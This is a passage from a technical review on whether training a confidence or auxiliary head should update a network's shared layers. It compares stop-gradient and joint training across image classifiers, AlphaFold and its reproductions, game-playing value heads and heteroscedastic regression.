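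When training an image classifier, Yoo and Kweon stopped the head's gradient from reaching the shared layers after 120 of 200 passes. This limits late interference, but determining how the head affected the classifier during the first 120 passes would require a comparison with a network trained without the head.

Kirchhof and colleagues later added a classification head and a loss-prediction head to a pretrained ViT-Base, a medium-sized image transformer. They trained it further on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Although they had detached the target, the two heads' gradients worked against each other in the shared layers, and both heads got worse as training went on. The problem had not been visible in the existing implementation because it stopped early, at roughly the twelfth pass on their plot. When they put a stop-gradient between the loss-prediction head and the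 shared layers, both heads improved steadily, and the loss-prediction head was at its best at the end of training.

This comparison is the most direct evidence that a confidence gradient can damage an image network, but the paper presents it as a pair of training curves. In the paper's numerical comparison, the new version combined the stop-gradient with a frozen backbone (the shared layers), no early stopping, and the pairwise loss in place of the squared error. The paper measures the backbone by Recall@1, the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour in the backbone's feature space belongs to the same class. It measures the confidence head by a form of AUROC, which shows how well the head's scores pick out the pictures whose nearest neighbour is wrong. Both measurements used datasets of birds, cars and products that the network had not trained on.

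Recall@1 rose by 0.065 ± 0.012 and the AUROC by 0.021 ± 0.030. The figure after ± is the distance from the median of five runs to the farthest run, not a confidence interval. The gain in Recall@1 is much larger than this spread, which is good evidence that the features improved. The change in AUROC ranges from −0.009 to +0.051, so the confidence estimates may have become slightly better or slightly worse. The results do suggest that freezing the backbone did little harm to the confidence estimates.

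Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the gain in Recall@1 to the removal of the confidence gradient. The training curves make this plausible, but the old version also updated the backbone with the classification loss, while the new version froze it. Further training on ImageNet classes could by itself have made the features less suitable for birds and cars. Testing a version with an unfrozen backbone and a stop-gradient on the confidence loss, using the same datasets, would separate the two causes.

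### The same ablation with other kinds of heads

Two papers from October 2026 measured the effect of the stop-gradient more directly, though neither concerns confidence. *Wiring Matters* (2026) studies robot controllers built on a model trained on images and text. An added head predicts affordances (what the robot can do with the objects in view), and its output feeds back into the controller.

| Robot controller | Average success |
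|---|---|
| No added head | 93.1% |
| Added head, gradient reaches the backbone | 85.5% |
| Added head, stop-gradient | 96.2% |

The same head lowered success by 7.6 points when its gradient reached the backbone and raised it by 3.1 when the gradient was blocked, with nothing else changed. Without a stop-gradient, the controller still handled objects as well as before, but it was worse at working out which object an instruction meant. *Wiring Matters* attributes this ability to the earlier training on pictures and text. Fine-tuning on a narrower task would probably erode such an ability first, since little in the new training maintains it.

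*FoAViS* (2026) describes a network that views an image in a series of glimpses, with a head that selects where to look next. Removing the stop-gradient lowered accuracy by 36.1% on ImageNet but by only 0.5% on a digit dataset. On two datasets that require a label for every pixel, it lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions by 6.2 and 7.0 points.

A drop like this could come from worse features or from looking in the wrong places. Accuracy after the first glimpse can distinguish the two, because that glimpse always falls on the centre of the picture, whatever the head has learned. On ImageNet, this accuracy was 52.1% with the stop-gradient and 21.4% without it, so the shared features must have become much worse. The unblocked gradient did not produce a better head either. When the researchers moved the heads to another frozen network, the head trained without a stop-gradient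 did about as well as the other on three datasets and slightly worse on ImageNet.

They also tried gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. In short single runs without a stop-gradient, clipping raised accuracy only from 23.1% to 24.4%, while the run with a stop-gradient reached 49.0%. The main cause of the lower accuracy was therefore not oversized steps but probably the direction of the added gradient.

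These results show that a small head can seriously damage a large backbone, but not how much damage a confidence head is likely to do. Learning where to look may require very different features from the main task, whereas estimating whether a label is right depends on much of the same information as predicting the label. The range in *FoAViS*, from 0.5% to 36.1% with the same design, suggests that results on one dataset are a poor guide to results on another.

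### How a confidence gradient could help

Confidence gradients could improve the main predictions because of that overlap in information. In the earlier example of patients, a confidence head would be more accurate if it had each patient's age, because the model's average loss was lower for the young than for the old. If the shared layers had discarded age, the confidence gradient would push them to represent it, and the main head could then use it to correct its probabilities. The main loss also rewards representing age, so the confidence loss would help most when the model was learning that feature slowly from the main loss alone.

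*Stream-based Active Learning by Exploiting Temporal Properties in Perception* (2023) provides some evidence for this. It uses loss prediction to select frames from car cameras for labelling, with a network that distinguishes road types such as city streets, motorways and construction sites. The researchers normally trained the network on both losses together until accuracy on held-out frames stopped improving, then detached the head and continued training. When they compared different detachment points, detaching made little difference on one dataset, and on another the network needed less labelled data if they never detached the head.

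That result favours the joint gradient, but it has two possible explanations. The shared features may have become better for recognising roads, or the head may have become better at choosing frames. Training both versions on the same frames would show which. The researchers also warn that too strong a confidence loss or a badly chosen detachment point lowers performance on the main task. They suggest training the initial model with and without the head, choosing settings that protect the main task, and only then tuning the ranking of the frames. They found that small changes in these settings had fairly little effect.

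Experiments with other auxiliary losses suggest that too little weight can also be a mistake. In *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (2024), a method that rescaled the gradients of the different tasks worked better when the researchers searched for auxiliary weights between 0.1 and 0.5 than when they fixed every weight at 0.1. A method that adjusted both the gradients and the loss weights did best. A designer who makes $\lambda$ tiny to avoid interference may give up a benefit without noticing.

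In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) trained a related head jointly with a language model. Their Direct Preference Head reads the last layer at the end of an answer and scores the answer. Training raises the score of the preferred answer in a pair and lowers the score of the other. On tasks with a known solution, the preferred answer was the correct one and the other was usually a wrong option chosen at random, so the score on those tasks works much like a confidence estimate. A user can sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

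The language model had 551 million parameters and the head had 19 million. The main runs gave equal weight to the head's loss and a form of preference training for the language model, and both gradients updated the shared layers. To limit the damage, the researchers added a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current and starting parameters. They then chose between the possible answers in two ways, by the language model's probabilities and by the head's scores.

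| Test | Before joint training, own probabilities | After joint training, own probabilities | After joint training, head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (GLUE) | 68.2 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| Common sense (GPT4All suite) | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 53.8 | 61.6 | 62.5 |

Choosing with the head gave better results than choosing by the model's own probabilities on all three averages, and choosing by those probabilities also worked better after joint training than before. Joint training is therefore compatible with large gains on the main task. But the preference training alone could have improved the model's own choices. Only a run with preference training and no head would show whether the head's gradient helped, hurt or made no difference.

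The evidence of harm is currently stronger than the evidence of benefit because the experiments on harm changed fewer things at once. This difference reflects how well researchers have tested each possibility, and a confidence gradient could still turn out to help in many systems.

### What a stop-gradient guarantees

If every input to the confidence head passes through a stop-gradient and the target is detached, no gradient from the confidence loss reaches the predictor's parameters. With the same initialization, data order and random numbers, the predictor then trains exactly as it would without the head. The cosine rule gives a weaker guarantee because it lets the added gradient change the path of training and protects only the endpoint.

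Stop-gradients can fail to keep the confidence loss from affecting the main model. A head like Yoo and Kweon's reads several layers, and if even one of those connections lacks a stop-gradient, the confidence loss also trains the shared layers. Gradient clipping can also let the confidence loss affect the main model's updates if it applies to all parameters together. Suppose the main gradient has length 3, the head's gradient has length 4 and the limit is 1. The combined length is 5, so clipping divides the main gradient by 5 instead of the 3 it would use without the head. Clipping the two sets of parameters separately avoids this.

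A stop-gradient blocks gradients only in the backward pass, so the confidence head's output can still affect the predictions. In *Wiring Matters*, the controller received the head's output as input, so the head changed the robot's actions even though its gradient never reached the backbone. This is how the robot could succeed more often than with a controller that had no head. Keeping the predictions exactly the same also requires keeping the confidence score out of the calculation that produces them.

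### What a stop-gradient gives up

A detached head uses features trained only on the main loss. These may leave out information the head needs, and the head can't add it because its gradients don't reach the shared layers. The two phases of ConfidNet's training by Corbière and colleagues show how much this can matter. The table compares both phases with the classifier's top probability, using the same precision-recall measure as before.

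| Confidence score | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's top probability | 36.1% | 71.3% |
| ConfidNet on frozen layers | 44.5% | 71.3% |
| ConfidNet with its own adjusted copy | 45.5% | 73.6% |

On the digits, the frozen layers already contained most of the information ConfidNet could use. On CIFAR-100, the version with frozen layers did no better than the top probability, and the whole improvement came from adjusting the copy. To keep the copy from drifting too far from the original, Corbière and colleagues lowered the learning rate and turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. They saw no improvement when they left dropout on.

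Kirchhof and colleagues' frozen-backbone head also did little better than the entropy of the predictor's own output probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many labels. The head's AUROC was higher on seven of thirteen datasets and lower on six. The head is still useful when the classification layer is too large to keep or the new task has different labels, but on this evidence it adds little information about which pictures are difficult. A result like this is expected from the theory of loss prediction when a small head uses the same features as a well-trained classifier.

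A larger head doesn't seem to solve the problem. Yoo and Kweon, Corbière and colleagues, and Kirchhof and colleagues all tried heads of different sizes and found that size made little or no difference. For ConfidNet, at least, changing the features worked, although adding layers on top of them had not.

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović found a sharper limit in language models. They trained their head on four frozen versions of Qwen1.5, an open language model, and again compared the head's choices with those implied by the model's own probabilities.

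| Frozen model | GLUE, own probabilities | GLUE, head | RACE, own probabilities | RACE, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 41.9 | 45.7 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| 0.5 billion, chat version | 39.8 | 49.0 | 50.3 | 46.9 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | 47.0 | 59.2 | 68.1 | 46.6 |
| 1.8 billion, chat version | 53.9 | 62.4 | 67.5 | 53.3 |

The head was better on every GLUE comparison and worse on every RACE comparison, by as much as 21.6 points. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović suggest the frozen layers do not gather enough information from a long passage into the single position the head reads. The language model can attend to the passage as it scores each word of an answer. They also observed the head learning more slowly on a frozen backbone, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. The gains on GLUE also need some caution, because the head had trained on those tasks while the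 frozen model had received no further training.

A designer who needs better features for the head can train a separate copy of the backbone, as Corbière and colleagues did, and leave the predictor untouched. For a large language model, this may take too many computing resources. Joint training with a penalty on parameter changes takes fewer, but the penalty only limits how far the shared layers move, and even a limited change could harm the answers. This method therefore needs the same check as any other joint training, a comparison with a predictor trained in the same way without the head.

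## Shared and separate confidence estimates in protein prediction and game play

Protein predictors and game-playing programs both estimate how good their own output is, and their designers have had to decide whether training that estimate should also change the layers it is computed from. Protein predictors have moved from shared towards separate training, but their developers have published almost no comparisons of the two. Game-playing researchers have published several, with some results favouring shared training and others favouring separate training.

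### pLDDT in AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of residues. It also gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, that estimates how accurate the predicted structure is around that residue. Biologists usually take a score above 70 to mean that the chain's backbone is roughly right there, and a score above 90 to mean that the side chains are probably right too.

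The score is a prediction of another number, the lDDT, which anyone can calculate once the true structure is known. For residue $i$, one takes all the neighbours within 15 ångströms in the true structure (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and checks how far the predicted structure gets each of those distances wrong. The formula, which MindSpore's *mindsponge.metrics.local distance difference test* gives with a reference to AlphaFold 2's supplement, is

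$$\text{lDDT}_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(f_{0.5} + f_1 + f_2 + f_4),$$

where $f_t$ is the share of distances that are wrong by less than $t$ ångströms. Suppose a residue has four neighbours and the errors are 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5.0. The four shares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, so the lDDT is 0.5625, or about 56 on the scale of 100.

pLDDT is a local score because its formula uses only short distances. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) cautions in its AlphaFold course that every domain (a compact section of the chain) can have a high pLDDT while the domains' relative positions remain uncertain. A different estimate, the predicted aligned error (PAE), measures that uncertainty by giving the expected error in one residue's position when the predicted and true structures are lined up on another residue.

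During training, AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure, the software calculates the lDDT of each residue, and a small head predicts the result. Because the target depends on the model's own structure, it changes for the same protein as the model gets better at folding it. The head uses the features from which the model builds the structure, and assigns probabilities to 50 bins, each two points wide. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct bin. In the example, the correct bin runs from 56 to 58, and a probability of 0.2 for that bin gives a loss of 1.61. The loss includes only proteins whose experimental structures have good resolution, since otherwise the head would learn to predict the experimenters' errors as well as the model's. The pLDDT is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities.

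AlphaFold 2's supplement gives the total loss for the main stage of training as

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,L_{\text{FAPE}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{aux}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{dist}} + 2.0\,L_{\text{MSA}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{conf}}.$$

The first two terms measure errors in the final structure and in intermediate versions of it. The third measures errors in predicted distances between residues, and the fourth measures errors in filling in hidden entries in a table of related protein sequences. The confidence loss has by far the smallest weight. A head that spreads its probability evenly over the 50 bins has a loss of 3.91, which adds 0.039 to the total.

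Such a small weight $\lambda$ can still train the head because AlphaFold 2 uses Adam, a training method that divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. The head's own parameters receive only the confidence gradient, so a factor of 0.01 shrinks both the gradient and the average, and the step stays about the same size. In the shared layers, the confidence gradient is added to much larger gradients, so the same factor greatly reduces its influence.

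AlphaFold 2 only partly protects its structure predictions from the confidence loss. In DeepMind's released code, a stop-gradient detaches the lDDT target, so the model can't lower this loss by changing its structure to match the estimate. But the confidence head's input features have no stop-gradient, so the loss still trains the shared layers. DeepMind tested removing many other parts of AlphaFold 2, including two of the auxiliary losses, but its published ablations don't include the confidence loss. We therefore don't know whether this loss made the structures better, worse or neither.

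### Generating a structure during AlphaFold 3's training

AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, predicts complexes of proteins with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes noise over many steps to produce a structure. Training adds a random amount of noise to the atom positions of a known structure and teaches the model to remove it in one step, instead of running the full process.

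This shortcut does not produce a realistic structure for training the confidence head. After one step, the model outputs a blurred average of many possible structures if the noise is strong, or a near copy of the true structure if the noise is weak, because the input was already close to it. Neither has the kinds of errors found in a finished prediction. AlphaFold 3 therefore also generates a complete structure during training, using fewer and larger steps than usual, which its developers call a mini-rollout. The confidence targets are computed by comparing this structure with the true one.

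The code for OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, generates the mini-rollout with gradients switched off (AlQuraishi Laboratory, 2026). Its default settings use 20 steps in training and 200 in normal use. Keeping the gradients would require storing the intermediate values of all 20 steps, and the confidence target would no longer be detached. A possible drawback of the shorter run is that the confidence head learns from structures that may contain more errors, or different ones, than those it will later judge.

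AlphaFold 3's confidence head also reads the output of the trunk, the large set of layers that processes the sequence before diffusion begins, so switching off gradients in the mini-rollout does not by itself isolate the shared layers. *Boltz-1* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which began as a reproduction of AlphaFold 3 from its supplement, reports that AlphaFold 3 trains its confidence head alongside the other parts but cuts off all gradients from the head to the rest of the model. This joint training with a stop-gradient prevents the head's training from changing the shared layers, which AlphaFold 2 allowed.

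AlphaFold 3 also multiplies the confidence loss by 0.0001, according to its supplement. Because the stop-gradient leaves the confidence and structure losses with no shared parameters, this weight doesn't set a trade-off between them. It could still affect training if gradient clipping applied to all parameters together. DeepMind published no version of AlphaFold 3 without the stop-gradient, so the case for its benefit here depends on the general argument and on experiments in other fields, such as those on image networks by Kirchhof and colleagues.

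### Separate training in Boltz and OpenFold3

Boltz-1 goes further by using a separate confidence model, trained after the structure model. AlphaFold 3's confidence head has four layers of the trunk's main type, while Boltz-1's confidence model has all the components of a full trunk, including 48 such layers. It starts with the structure model's trained weights, and training then adapts this copy to judge structures, leaving the original unchanged. Wohlwend and colleagues took the idea from language models, where researchers often fine-tune a copy of the model that writes answers into a reward model that scores them.

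The copy also receives information that AlphaFold 3's head does not. At every diffusion step, a small recurrent module reads the denoising model's internal features and updates a running summary, which the confidence model takes as input. The confidence model therefore has some information about how the structure was generated, as well as the structure itself. The last layers of new components start at zero so that they don't disturb the copied weights at the beginning of training.

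This arrangement resembles the adjusted copy that Corbière and colleagues made of their image classifier. It takes much more computation than AlphaFold 3's small head, because Boltz-1 needs a second trunk, and the trunk is the part whose computation grows with the cube of the input's length. Wohlwend and colleagues say they trained the two separately so that they could experiment on structure and confidence independently. They don't claim that sharing had harmed the structures.

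They also present no evidence that the larger confidence model is better. They tried their changes to AlphaFold 3 on a smaller version of the network and kept those that helped, but they lacked the resources to run direct ablations at full size. Their 2024 preprint appeared before the large confidence model had finished training, so its comparison with a rival program, Chai-1, tests only the structure model. The comparison doesn't show how much the extra layers, the copied weights or the diffusion features would each contribute to any improvement in the confidence estimates.

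*Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) kept the separate stages, training the structure model first, then the confidence model, and then a module that predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. The released code detaches both the trunk's features and the predicted atom positions before passing them to the confidence module.

OpenFold3 stays closer to AlphaFold 3. According to the OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report*, the main change to the schedule is that the PAE head trains from the start with the rest of the model, rather than in a final fine-tuning stage. If the head is detached, this only gives it more training and can't affect the structures, but otherwise the PAE loss has influenced the trunk for all 155,000 steps. The main training loop passes the trunk's features to the heads with gradients attached, so any stop-gradient has to be inside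 the heads. This arrangement makes sense because the same module contains a head that predicts distances between residues, which is part of the main task and should train the trunk. The technical report follows AlphaFold 3's recipe in most respects, but it doesn't mention a stop-gradient or compare early and late PAE training.

The code also has a setting, off by default, that trains only the confidence heads by switching off gradients in the trunk's repeated processing layers and skipping the diffusion loss. Another setting controls how often the heads can use the trunk's features for pairs of residues. The example in OpenFold3's training guide sets this to 80% of training steps, so the heads have to rely more on the generated structure in the other 20%. This probably makes the heads less likely to base their scores only on how difficult a protein is, which would give similar scores to good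 and bad structures of the same protein.

That distinction matters because the confidence score determines which structure most users see. AlphaFold 3's public server generates five structures per job and, according to EMBL-EBI, shows the one with the best ranking score at the top. OpenFold3's default ranking score weights confidence in the interfaces between molecules at 0.8 and confidence in the overall structure at 0.2, with further terms for disordered regions and colliding atoms. A poor confidence head can therefore lead to users seeing a worse structure, even when a stop-gradient keeps its training from changing the rest of the network.

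The OpenFold3 Team measured this effect by comparing ranked performance (the accuracy of the structure with the highest confidence) with oracle performance (the accuracy of the best structure generated). On complexes of proteins and small molecules, OpenFold3-preview2 fell further behind AlphaFold 3 in ranked performance than in oracle performance, because it generated good structures but failed to choose them. On antibodies bound to their targets, its oracle performance improved more with additional samples than that of Protenix-v1, another reproduction of AlphaFold 3, but Protenix-v1 had better ranked performance. These results show that a program can be good at generating structures without being equally good at estimating its confidence in them. The cause is unclear, since the programs differ in data, training and code as well as in their confidence heads.

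One possible cause is a mistake in the target. The OpenFold3 Team found that the previous version had applied the 15-ångström limit incorrectly when calculating lDDT, so the set of distances it checked varied with the quality of the prediction. This would happen, for example, if the limit applied to the predicted distances. If a residue were placed 40 ångströms from its true neighbours, the calculation would then omit those distances, and the errors in them would not lower the score. The team fixed the mistake in OpenFold3-preview2 but did not measure its effect separately.

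A model's confidence estimates can also influence a later predictor through its training data. To build a training set for OpenFold3-preview2, the team used an open version of AlphaFold 2 to predict two structures for each of about 13 million protein sequences, then kept the one that the older model's confidence head scored higher.

### Value heads in game play

A game-playing network usually has a policy head, which gives a probability to each possible move, and a value head, which estimates the eventual result. If $z$ is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of position $s$ is

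$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,z \mid s\,],$$

the average result when the program itself plays on from $s$. The value head is therefore a form of self-evaluation, because the correct estimate changes when the program's play changes. A position may be winning for a strong program and losing for a weak one. Unlike pLDDT, the value concerns future moves, and it also depends on the opponent and on how good the position is. Some researchers use similar value estimates as confidence scores for language models.

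The best-known experiment in favour of sharing comes from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing against itself. It chose moves with a search that used the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to judge the positions they led to. One network produced both outputs and trained on the loss

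$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term compares the value with the result. In the second, $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$ and $\pi_a$ is the search's, so the network learns to predict the search's probabilities. The third term keeps the parameters small. The first two terms have equal weight, which works because results and values lie between −1 and 1.

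AlphaGo Zero's predecessors used separate networks for policy and value. To compare the designs, Silver and colleagues trained combined and separate networks on the same fixed set of self-play games, using both an older and a newer type of layer. Each network then played using the same search, with five seconds per move. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting the moves of human professionals but better at predicting the results of their games. The program using it was about 600 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97%.

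This gain reflects faster search as well as shared features, because a combined network calculates both outputs in one pass and so lets the program examine more positions in five seconds. Silver and colleagues attribute part of the gain to this saving but consider the shared features more important, arguing that two objectives keep the network from specialising too narrowly in either. A match with the same number of positions searched per move would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. The small loss in move prediction is also hard to interpret, because human professionals don't always play the best move.

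The lower value error is consistent with a memorisation problem that Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so a separate value network trained on complete human games memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on training games and 0.37 on new ones. They solved the problem by generating 30 million training positions, each from a different self-play game, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. In a combined network, the policy loss supplies a separate target for every position, so the shared layers have to learn more than which game a position came from. Even so, when Silver and colleagues trained the combined network on human games in 2017, they reduced the weight of the value loss to 0.01 to avoid memorisation.

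### Separate phases in Phasic Policy Gradient

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, had the opposite concern, that policy and value interfere with each other when they share layers. They worked with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which a network plays, collects rewards and is trained to make successful actions more probable. Actions count as successful if they lead to more reward than the value estimate predicted. If the estimate is a total reward of 5 and the network collects 8, training makes the actions it took more probable. The value head is used only during training, since the policy can play without it.

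Their method, PPG, alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, policy and value have separate networks, so the value loss can't change the policy's features. After 32 rounds of this, an auxiliary phase trains a second value head on top of the policy network. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(V(s) - \hat{V})^2\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)\bigr].$$

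The first part trains the policy network to predict the reward still to come, $\hat V$. The second penalises changes in its action probabilities from their values before the phase, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). The policy network can thus gain features useful for estimating value while continuing to act almost as before. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović's penalty on parameter changes has a similar purpose, but PPG's penalty applies to the outputs, so it doesn't directly limit changes to the internal layers.

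On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, PPG needed considerably less play to learn than PPO with a shared network. Performance fell when the auxiliary phases were too frequent, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that these phases interfered with the policy. They also tried a single-network version, in which a stop-gradient blocked the value loss during the policy phase but not during the auxiliary phase. It performed nearly as well as the two-network version, so the benefit seems to depend mostly on when the value gradient reaches the shared layers, and much less on extra parameters.

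PPG's auxiliary phase exists to provide shared features, so PPG is not evidence against them. PPG also trains the value estimate more times on each piece of data than PPO does, and Cobbe and colleagues found that this extra training helped, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of sharing. In a fully shared network, the policy and the value estimate have to be trained on the same data equally often, although the policy does best with little reuse.

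The two systems differ in ways that could explain why full sharing worked for one and not the other. In AlphaGo Zero, the search needs an accurate value at every move, so a better value can make up for slightly worse move predictions. In PPO, sharing can damage the policy's features, and a better value estimate helps the policy only by improving its training signal. PPO's policy gradient is also much noisier because PPO evaluates each action by the rewards that happened to follow it, whereas AlphaGo Zero's policy learns from a full set of move probabilities produced by a search. The size of PPO's rewards varies between games, so a fixed weight on the value loss may be too small in one game and too large in another.

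Later work on Go supports sharing. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program whose combined network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point of the board. These predictions give the shared layers up to 361 results to learn from per game instead of one. Wu estimated that they made training about 1.65 times as efficient.

In other reinforcement learning tasks, the evidence has tended to favour separate networks. For *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents to control simulated bodies and found that separate networks did better than shared ones in four of five environments. These agents received joint angles and speeds instead of images, so they had less to gain from shared visual processing.

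Raileanu and Fergus (2021) explain in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* why sharing can also hurt when agents do learn from images. Two levels of a game may require the same jump at the start but have different expected rewards because one level is longer. To predict those rewards accurately, the value head has to distinguish the levels, perhaps by their backgrounds. The policy would do better to ignore the background, since it will be different in new levels. Their agents with separate policy and value networks performed better than PPO on levels not seen in training. In the earlier example of patients, by contrast, age was useful both for the prediction and for the estimate of its loss.

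Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what the policy and value networks learn when they share no layers. The policy network learned mainly information relevant to choosing actions, and the value network learned mainly information about expected reward and how the game changes over time. They also found that the value network affected which parts of a game the agent explored during training. Separating the layers removed the interference between features, but the value estimates still determined which actions PPO reinforced, and therefore the data the policy was trained on next.

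## Confidence that changes the weight of training examples

In PPO, the value estimates affect the policy even when the two networks share no layers, because they determine how strongly training reinforces each action. Some ordinary predictors similarly use their confidence output in the main loss, where it reduces the weight of low-confidence examples. Training can then reduce the loss on a hard example either by improving the prediction or by lowering the confidence, and lowering the confidence is often easier.

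### Hints in exchange for a penalty

The confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor works this way. They compare it to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose a few marks for each one. During training, the software mixes the classifier's probabilities with the correct answer, and the mixture contains more of the answer when confidence is low. If $p$ is the probability of the true label and $c$ the confidence, the main loss uses

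$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)$$

in place of $p$, and the total loss is $-\log p' - \lambda \log c$. At $c=1$ the classifier gets no help, and at $c=0$ it gets the whole answer.

Suppose $p=0.1$ and $c=0.2$. Then $p'=0.02+0.8=0.82$, and the main loss falls from 2.30 to 0.20. With $\lambda=1$ the penalty is 1.61, so the total is 1.81, which is still lower than the loss without the hint. But the hint also weakens the training signal, because it reduces the size of the main loss's slope with respect to $p$ from $1/p=10$ to $c/p'=0.2/0.82$, or about 0.24. A picture that the classifier gets badly wrong therefore has about a fortieth of its usual influence on the classifier.

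The confidence that minimises the total loss for a given $p$ is

$$c = \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p)}$$

if $p$ is below $1/(1+\lambda)$, and 1 otherwise. At this confidence, the slope on the true label's score (the number that the network converts into a probability) has size $\lambda p$. In ordinary training it is $1-p$. With $\lambda=1$, a picture with $p=0.1$ gets a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.9, and one with $p=0.01$ gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. The worse the prediction, the less training does to correct it.

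Without the penalty, setting $c=0$ would bring the loss to zero on every picture, and the classifier would learn nothing. The penalty prevents this because $-\log c$ grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0. In DeVries and Taylor's experiments, the confidence drifted to 1 instead. Judging by the formula, this may have happened because $c=1$ minimises the loss on every training picture once the classifier fits them so well that every $p$ exceeds $1/(1+\lambda)$.

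They adjust $\lambda$ to keep the average penalty near a target value, called the budget, which they set to 0.3. If the average penalty is above the budget, $\lambda$ rises and hints add more to the loss. If it is below, $\lambda$ falls and hints add less, so some pictures keep a confidence below 1.

In a milder form of the collapse to zero, the network sometimes relied on hints when it could have learned a complicated boundary between classes. DeVries and Taylor therefore gave hints on only half of each batch. In the example, the slope averaged over steps with and without a hint is $(10+0.24)/2$, or about 5.1, so a picture keeps at least half its usual influence. They also cropped, flipped and partly masked the training pictures at random so that the classifier would keep making mistakes. When it made none, the branch began to give low confidence to easy pictures, probably because it still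 had to use up the budget.

With all these measures in place, the branch changed accuracy very little. Test error fell by 0.07 to 0.12 points for three networks trained on photographs of house numbers, and rose by 0.16 to 0.22 points for three trained on CIFAR-10. DeVries and Taylor conclude that the branch neither harms nor significantly improves the classifier. The direction was the same for all three networks on each dataset, so there may be a small real effect, but the extra error on CIFAR-10 is acceptable given what the branch was meant to do. On one CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for recognising pictures from outside the training data rose from 93.9% to 97.1%. These figures don't measure how much the hints would harm accuracy without the countermeasures.

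### Regression with a learned variance

The same problem occurs in regression, where the network predicts a number, such as a person's age from a photograph. In heteroscedastic regression, the network gives each input both a mean $\mu$, which is its prediction, and a variance $\sigma^2$, which is its estimate of the squared error. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a normal distribution. Without its constant term, it is

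$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Only the second term contains $\mu$, so the slope on the mean is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},$$

the error divided by the variance. Take two points that both have an error of 1, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 25. Their slopes are 1 and 0.04. If the network trained on half the squared error alone, both slopes would be 1.

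The slope of the NLL with respect to the variance is zero when $\sigma^2=(y-\mu)^2$, so training moves the variance towards the squared error. At that value, the slope with respect to the mean has size $1/|y-\mu|$, which is 0.2 for a point with an error of 5 and 10 for a point with an error of 0.1. The point with the larger error therefore has a fiftieth of the other's influence on the mean, whereas under squared error it would have 50 times as much.

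Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how this can make a poor early fit persist. They trained a small network on points from a sine wave, $0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with very little noise. With squared error, the network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the NLL, it still missed part of the wave after 10 million, and changing the optimizer, the settings or the architecture didn't help.

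The network first fitted roughly a straight line through the wave, and its predicted variance rose to match the errors. Errors above and below the line largely cancelled, so the mean changed little. Eventually the fit improved at one end, and the predicted variance fell there. A flat line through this wave leaves a variance of about 0.08, while a correct fit leaves only the noise variance of 0.0001, so each well-fitted point has about 800 times the weight of a badly fitted one. The features became more detailed where the fit was already good and stayed coarse elsewhere, which made the rest of the wave even harder to fit. By the end, points in the worst region had about a hundredth of the weight they would have had under equal weighting.

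The true wave still minimises the NLL, but the network fails to reach it because the variance it predicts has nearly removed the gradient that would take it there.

Seitzer and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation in which a network predicts how an object will move in response to an agent's action. A network trained with the NLL predicted high variance for a fraction of the data points and learned little from them. The researchers found that these were the most important points, where the agent and the object interacted in a non-trivial way.

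### Restoring the lost gradient

To reduce the effect, Seitzer and colleagues multiply the loss on each example by a power of its own variance. Their loss, β-NLL, is

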